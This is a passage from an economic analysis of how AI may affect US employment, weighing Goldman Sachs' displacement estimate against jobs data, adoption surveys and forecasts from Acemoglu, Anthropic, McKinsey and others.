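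Richard Hanania, who listed managers' reasons for keeping staff, finds no sign of AI in the economic statistics. He points out that the world economy grew 2.9% a year in 2023–2025, compared with 3.2% in the 2010s. He also cites a May 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, and sees almost no movement in that direction.

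Hanania's figures are a fair reply to anyone who expected AI to transform the economy by 2025, but they hardly test Goldman's forecast, because the bank never expected a measurable effect on growth before 2027. Amodei's five-year window also runs until 2030. Narayanan's argument is harder for Goldman to answer because it gives a reason displacement could stay low even after most companies have adopted AI. His argument depends on how much checking AI continues to need, and that work will also shrink if AI becomes reliable enough for companies to stop reviewing each result.

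### Independent studies of young workers

In the best-known study from outside the bank, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford's Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records up to June 2026 from ADP, a company that handles payroll for employers of millions of Americans. They found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

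The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. If employment in the less exposed group had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed group would have fallen from 100 to 89. If the less exposed group had grown to 125, the exposed group would have grown slightly, to 101. In either case, much of the gap could come from people employers never hired. They would count toward the 3% that Briggs attributes to slower hiring, not his 9%.

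Economists at Google were among the critics of the first version of the study in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The obvious rival explanation is higher interest rates and the end of the technology hiring boom, because the occupations most exposed to AI include many in which companies had hired too many beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to control for other economic shocks. The 2026 revision adds a stronger argument: the gap has widened steadily since they first reported it, whereas a hiring boom that ended in 2022 should matter less each year.

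A widening gap could also have other causes. For example, companies may have moved more junior programming and customer service work abroad. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in both the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The similar findings in both countries make a statistical accident unlikely, but the early start suggests that AI was not the only cause.

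When hiring is weak everywhere, beginners suffer first because they don't yet have jobs. Only a difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI can be evidence of its effect, so the Stanford economists compared young workers across those occupations. The size of that difference seems to vary by country. Goldman's August estimate for beginners was roughly three times as large in Australia as in the United States.

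### The November jobs report and productivity

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates of job gains to 3,000 for September and 144,000 for October, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Job growth over the three months averaged 47,000 a month, almost the same as over the previous year.

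The bureau estimates employment from a sample of employers and treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is larger than about 122,000 jobs. The difference between November's loss of 6,000 and the expected gain of 90,000 is smaller than that. Any plausible monthly effect of AI is also too small to detect in the total, so economists have to look for it in particular industries and age groups.

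Economists disagreed about what the report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the country was close to full employment and companies could not create many jobs because few people were left to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the report "shockingly weak" and pointed to how few industries were hiring. Rainey, who quotes both, reports that the labor force had shrunk by a million people in a year.

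A shrinking labor force can explain slow job growth even if AI has no effect. But a shortage of workers should also push up pay, and hourly wages had risen by only 3% in a year, less than the 3.7% rise in prices, which suggests that companies' demand for workers was weak too. AI could be one reason, as could the high interest rates and inflation mentioned in CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

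The industry figures aren't clear evidence of AI displacement either. The information sector, which includes software publishing, lost about 33,000 jobs from August to October. Professional and business services, which employ lawyers, accountants, consultants and many office staff, gained 269,000 in the year to October. If AI were already replacing office workers on a large scale, this sector should have been among the first to shrink.

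In March, Goldman economist Ronnie Walker still found no "meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption at the economy-wide level", according to Fortune. He should have found one if companies were already using AI to produce the same output with far fewer people. After the November jobs report, BNP Paribas economist Andrew Husby described a "new normal" in which job growth is slow and productivity accounts for more of economic growth, but Rainey does not quote him as crediting AI.

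### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Goldman's reports give these readings for 2026:

| Goldman report | Share of US establishments using AI |
|---|---|
| March | Under 19% |
| Late May | 19.5% |
| October | 23% |
| December | 25.0% |

*AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the March figure. Older figures are lower partly because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. The bureau now asks about AI in "any business function", which would include a restaurant owner using a chatbot to write advertisements.

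Businesses have adopted AI faster than they expected to. In late May, 22.7% expected to be using it within six months, and the actual share was 2.3 points higher. In December, 28.2% expected to be using it within six months.

The adoption rate counts a shop with three employees the same as an office with 400. Large workplaces use AI more, so more than a quarter of employees probably work somewhere that has adopted it. The rate also doesn't measure how widely each business uses AI. *US AI tracker* (2026), by the forecasting company Oxford Economics, found in May that more than two-thirds of adopters used AI in only a few functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy and IT. If that was still true in December, no more than about 8% of US establishments were using AI widely.

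Limited use of AI can explain why large gains in experiments have not appeared in the national statistics. In the academic studies that Goldman collects, AI raises productivity by an average of 23% in the work examined. If a quarter of the economy used AI for a tenth of its work and gained 23% on that part, national productivity would rise by about 0.6% (0.25 × 0.1 × 23%) over several years, which economists would struggle to detect.

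### Slow adoption, postponed losses or a small effect

The low level of job loss in 2026 has three possible explanations. Companies may not yet use AI enough to replace many people. They may already be able to replace people but be waiting for a recession to do it, as Briggs's theory implies. Or AI may never displace many workers, as Narayanan and Hanania expect.

Slow adoption fits the evidence best. Job losses are largest where companies already have AI tools that can do much of the work, as in call centers, and hard to find elsewhere. In March Goldman still found no link between AI use and productivity across the economy, as one would expect if most companies were only trying AI out. This finding is also a reason to doubt that companies are simply delaying job cuts until a recession. A company that used AI to do its clerks' work but kept the clerks would have spare capacity and could grow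 without hiring. If many companies had done this, Goldman should have found higher productivity where more businesses used AI.

Low layoffs and weak hiring are still compatible with some postponement. Companies may have a few more people than they need and be letting the number fall as staff resign.

A permanently small effect is harder to reconcile with the evidence from call centers and the widening gap for young workers, but it is still possible for the economy as a whole. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May that, by Goldman's measure, the mismatch between workers and available jobs had fallen below its pre-pandemic level. That measure should have risen if AI had already left large numbers of office workers looking for jobs that no longer existed.

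The 2026 data can't settle whether Goldman's estimate is right, as a rough calculation (not Goldman's) shows. Peng estimated that replacement was eliminating about 300,000 jobs a year, or 0.18% of employment. By Briggs's historical ratios, a 1% productivity gain from technology eliminates 0.7–0.8% of jobs, counting both job losses and slower hiring. At that rate, a productivity gain of about 0.25% would account for the losses Peng found. The data are therefore consistent with Briggs's 9%, because AI may have delivered only a small part of the 15% productivity uplift. They are equally consistent with a much smaller total if the gains stop at a few percent.

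A good measurement of how much AI has raised productivity so far would be more useful than another count of layoffs. If AI had already raised productivity by 1%, Briggs's ratios would imply 1.1 to 1.3 million jobs lost or never filled. Nobody has found losses on that scale, so his ratios would look too high for AI.

Other observations would separate the explanations as adoption spreads:

| What to watch | If adoption has been slow | If companies are waiting for a recession | If the effect is small |
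|---|---|---|---|
| Industries where most companies use AI widely | Job losses rise, even in a growing economy | Hiring slows but layoffs stay low | Employment grows about as fast as elsewhere |
| Productivity in those industries | Rises as jobs disappear | Rises before most jobs disappear | Rises little, or rises along with employment |
| Exposed occupations in a recession | Losses depend mainly on how far adoption has gone | Losses jump and most of the jobs don't return | Losses and recovery are like those in past recessions |

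Economists may be able to start making these comparisons before a recession. Briggs and Kodnani wrote in 2023 that the ten-year productivity boom would start once about half of businesses used AI. The adoption rate rose by 5.5 percentage points in the six months to December 2026. At that pace it would reach 50% in early 2029, although slower growth in adoption among small businesses could delay this. If companies were using AI for much of their work by then and employment in exposed occupations was still growing normally, slow adoption could no longer explain the lack of job losses.

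## Other forecasts, and what follows if AI adds more or less than 15%

Briggs multiplies the job-loss elasticity by the bank's forecast productivity gain of 15%, so any error in that forecast changes the 9% displacement estimate proportionally. The table keeps his elasticity of 0.5–0.6 and changes only the productivity gain. The calculations are not Goldman's and use the 163.6 million people employed in October.

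| Uplift | Displaced workers | Number of people | Jobs lost to slower hiring | Extra unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5–3% | 4.1–4.9 million | 1% | 0.1 points |
| 15% | 7.5–9% | 12.3–14.7 million | 3% | 0.4 points |
| 30% | 15–18% | 24.5–29.4 million | 6% | 0.9 points |

The last column is based on the higher number of displaced workers, and assumes that the job losses are spread evenly over ten years and that each worker needs six months to find a new job.

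The top of Briggs's elasticity range gives a fifth more displaced workers than the bottom, while a 30% rise in productivity from AI gives six times as many as a 5% rise. Both rises are within the range of Goldman's 2023 scenarios, which imply total gains of about 3% to 33% over ten years.

The bank's August 2025 range of 3–14% of workers probably doesn't cover uncertainty about the uplift, since that study also used 15%, according to Lichtenberg. If the range reflects only different rates of job loss, uplifts of 5–30% would widen it to 1–28%.

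### The case for a smaller uplift

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He used a standard rule of growth accounting, in which the gain for the whole economy is the share of tasks that AI takes over or speeds up, multiplied by the average cost saving on them:

TFP gain = tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saving = 20% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

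The 20% came from a study of the tasks that language models could help with. The 23% came from computer vision research at Neil Thompson's MIT laboratory, which found that automation would save companies money on only about that share of the visual work a machine could do. For the last number, Acemoglu started from experiments in which AI cut labor costs by about 27%, then reduced that figure because labor is only part of the cost of a task. He then lowered the whole estimate to 0.53% because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks and he expected AI to help less with hard ones.

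A TFP gain of 0.66% would raise output per hour by about 1.1% (0.66 ÷ 0.62) once companies have invested in equipment to match. With Briggs's elasticity, that would displace 0.5–0.6% of workers, or about one million people.

In the same units, Goldman's 15% is about 9.3%, or 14 times Acemoglu's figure. Most of the gap comes from adoption. Goldman assumes businesses will eventually automate all the work AI can do, which is a quarter of all work, while Acemoglu assumes they will automate 4.6% of all work within ten years. The rest of the gap comes from the larger gain Goldman assumes on each task.

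Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2022 and 2023, and the 23% is probably the most out of date. By June 2026, Goldman's economists had found that AI agents for writing software cost much less than human developers, according to 卜, though other kinds of work still faced more obstacles. They expected falling prices for AI use to make more jobs worth automating. If every exposed task became worth automating and nothing else changed, Acemoglu's formula would give a 4.6% rise in output per hour, close to the first row of the table. To reach 15%, the saving on each task would also have to more than triple.

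AI could displace many workers even if it raises productivity only slightly. In June 2026, Acemoglu forecast net job losses of less than 2–4% within five years. That allows for far more than the one million displaced workers that his 2024 productivity figure implies at Briggs's elasticity. He may now expect larger productivity gains, but his earlier work with Restrepo suggests another explanation. They described "so-so" technologies, which are barely cheaper than the workers they replace. If a chatbot costs 95% of a clerk's pay, the employer saves only 5%, but the clerk still loses the job. Productivity rises little, so there is little extra income to create other jobs.

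Other academic forecasts are also low. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated in September 2025 that AI would raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, California Insider reported in *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*. If hours worked stay the same, a 1.5% gain would displace 1.2 to 1.5 million people at Briggs's elasticity.

Gains inside companies have also spread slowly. The same article cites a *Harvard Business Review* analysis from that month, which found that productivity initially fell at many companies because employees sent colleagues poor AI drafts that others had to redo. By November 2026, however, output per worker was rising fast in a few industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrank, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). Those industries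 fit Briggs's account of technology and jobs, but a few industries cannot raise national productivity by 15%.

### The case for a larger or faster uplift

The 15% depends on a limit on task difficulty that Briggs and Kodnani set in March 2023. AI models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Peter McCrory, who heads economic research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the range of tasks AI models can complete on their own was doubling every four to seven months.

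McCrory has also estimated that current models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, according to 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, an account of McCrory's conversation with the economist Jason Furman at Harvard. Over ten years, that would raise productivity by nearly 20%, which at Briggs's elasticity implies 16 to 20 million displaced workers. McCrory based the estimate on how long tasks take people who use Anthropic's models. These users are mostly well-paid professionals who choose which tasks they bring to AI, so their time savings may be larger than other workers would get. On the other hand, the estimate doesn't account for further improvements in the models.

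He explained the weak national figures as a *J-curve*, in which productivity stagnates or falls while companies pay for reorganization and rises only later. For example, a large company may keep its records in separate systems that the AI cannot read, and has to connect them before the AI is much use. Early results would be just as disappointing if the technology had little to offer, so they cannot show whether AI will add 5% or 15%.

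Tests on real work show that AI is still far from replacing employees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for employees, including the two models that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch's staff do research at computers, which should suit AI better than most jobs do. But a model that falls short of that standard can still let four people do the work of five, which is all Briggs's estimate requires.

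The business professor Ethan Mollick tested one of the same models before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. He also writes that the remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. That weakens Thompson's argument that AI's mistakes make it hard to use in place of a worker.

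The speed of adoption matters as much as the size of the uplift. Even very capable AI has no economic effect if nobody uses it, as Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, points out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model in which AI automates a growing share of office and other mental work and displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gives the results for 2030:

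| Scenario | US output compared with no AI | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | About 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

In the modest scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI matters about as much as the internet did. The extreme scenario probably requires AI systems that improve themselves. If Goldman's 15% arrived evenly starting in 2026, it would add nearly 6% by 2030, which is between the modest and substantial scenarios. In the substantial scenario, unemployment is only slightly above October's 4.2%, which supports Briggs's claim that the economy can absorb a gradual transition. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in forecasts of large gains, but it has no obvious reason to publish one with unemployment near 12%.

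### Why more capable AI could break the elasticity

In the table at the start of this section, a 30% uplift adds less than one point to unemployment. Korinek and colleagues get a gain of similar size in their extreme scenario, but unemployment rises by nearly eight points. Speed explains only part of the difference. Their gain takes four years instead of ten, and by the end of that period output is growing at more than seven times its current pace. If that means about 14% a year instead of 2%, Briggs's historical ratio of 0.3–0.4 points of unemployment for each 1% gain would still give a rise of only four to five points.

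The historical ratios come from technologies that could each do a narrow range of work. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, gives the example of the spreadsheet, which did in seconds what took an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants kept their jobs because their judgment became more valuable once calculations were quick.

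When higher productivity lowers prices, the extra business can save some jobs, but a system that could do most tasks would remove some of that protection. Suppose software raises productivity by 15% at an insurance company with 100 claims clerks. The company could then handle the same number of claims with 87 clerks. If lower prices bring in 5% more claims, it would need 91, so the extra business saves four jobs. But if AI can settle a claim from start to finish, the company can handle the extra claims by paying for more computing, without saving any jobs. The number of displaced clerks then depends on how many claims AI can settle and at what price, and the past ratio between productivity and job loss doesn't help predict either.

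The same change would make it harder to find another job. Displaced workers used to move into work that the new machines couldn't do. If AI can also do much of the new work, people will search for longer, and neither the unemployment ratio nor the job-loss elasticity will hold. Anthropic (2026) warned in its economic policy framework that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor". The framework cites economic models in which output doubles while wages collapse. In the extreme scenario, McCrory said, workers' share of national income falls by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 60%. Their share has fallen since the early 2000s, but by much less.

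Jobs that AI cannot do would slow this process. Furman pointed out that the parts of the economy nobody can automate may hold back growth in the rest. For example, a hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses to treat patients. The need for such workers would keep many people employed, but it could also raise the number of office jobs lost for each 1% gain in national productivity, because automating those office jobs would add less to productivity.

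For these reasons, the 30% row in the first table is much less reliable than the 5% row. If AI adds 5%, it will resemble the technologies in Briggs's data. If it adds 30% because it can do most office work by itself, displacement could be well above 18%.

### What other forecasters count

*Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026) took its figure from a McKinsey report published the same day, 29 September 2026. Goldman's old estimate of 6–7% also converts to about 11 million workers, but the two figures measure different things. In the McKinsey report, Ramírez and colleagues estimate how many workers may have to change *occupation* by 2035 as some occupations shrink. A claims clerk who loses a job and becomes a claims clerk elsewhere counts in Briggs's 9% but not in McKinsey's 11 million. The McKinsey report also covers other kinds of automation and broader economic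 trends, so "AI displacement" is too narrow a description.

McKinsey's range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how quickly companies automate and how far that reduces their need for workers. Ramírez and colleagues expect automation to remove work equal to 36 million jobs, more than twice Briggs's 15 million, and growth to create demand for more than 40 million. In a summary titled *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, co-author Catlin (2026) therefore stresses that the country will have more jobs in 2035 than today. Much of the change would happen within occupations, but according to the report, only about one in seven of the workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining.

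Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known pessimistic forecast. In 2025 he warned of 10–20% unemployment and said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In June 2026 he added that large, lasting job losses might be inherent in a technology that copies such a wide range of human mental abilities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026).

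Press reports of his warning have since varied in strength. On 3 November, Ishtiaque (2026) left "entry-level" out of the headline, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, although the article's summary describes AI *disrupting* half of entry-level office jobs. On 25 November, Puri (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* only that AI could replace "some" of them. These are journalists' summaries, so the milder wording doesn't show that Amodei has changed his mind.

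McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treats this as a refutation of CEO Dario Amodei's forecast, but McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was predicting the next few years.

Half of entry-level office jobs may be fewer than 15 million. If a tenth of all US jobs were entry-level office jobs, half would be about eight million. Amodei and Briggs differ much more on unemployment. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% would mean 10 to 27 million more unemployed people than in October, while Briggs expects fewer than two million more. Amodei's lower figure of 10% is close to the extreme scenario that his company's economists modeled.

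Economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale and other institutions surveyed experts about a future in which AI advances as rapidly as some in Silicon Valley predict. In that case, about 10 million people could leave the labor force permanently by 2050, according to Human Resources Director's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. People who leave the labor force don't count as unemployed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expects no significant displacement over the next decade, Gizmodo reports.

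| Forecaster | What the number counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs, October 2026 | Gross displacement | About ten years | Up to 9%, or 15 million |
| Ramírez and colleagues, September 2026 | Workers who have to change occupation | By 2035 | 11 million (6–16 million) |
| Acemoglu, June 2026 | Net job loss | Five years | Less than 2–4%, or 3.3–6.5 million |
| Amodei, 2025, still in the news in November 2026 | Gross loss of entry-level office jobs | One to five years | Half of them |
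| Experts in the Chicago Fed survey, 2026 | Net exits from the labor force if AI advances rapidly | By 2050 | 10 million |

Exposure figures often appear alongside these forecasts, but they don't predict how many jobs will be lost or by when. Fortune (2025) reported in November an MIT estimate that AI could already do work worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. McKinsey's 57% of work hours also measures what machines could do. The human resources association SHRM (2026) estimated that about one in five US jobs was already at least half automated. After allowing for nontechnical obstacles, it put 5.1% of jobs, or 7.9 million, at high risk of displacement. This is closer to what Briggs measures, but it describes current risk and doesn't estimate how many of those workers will lose their jobs.

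Most of these numbers can be right at the same time. AI could displace 15 million people while 11 million of them change occupation and total employment falls by 2%. Amodei's unemployment forecast is the exception, because with Briggs's elasticity, even 10% unemployment would require AI to raise productivity by 30% within about three years and each displaced worker to spend a full year looking for a job.
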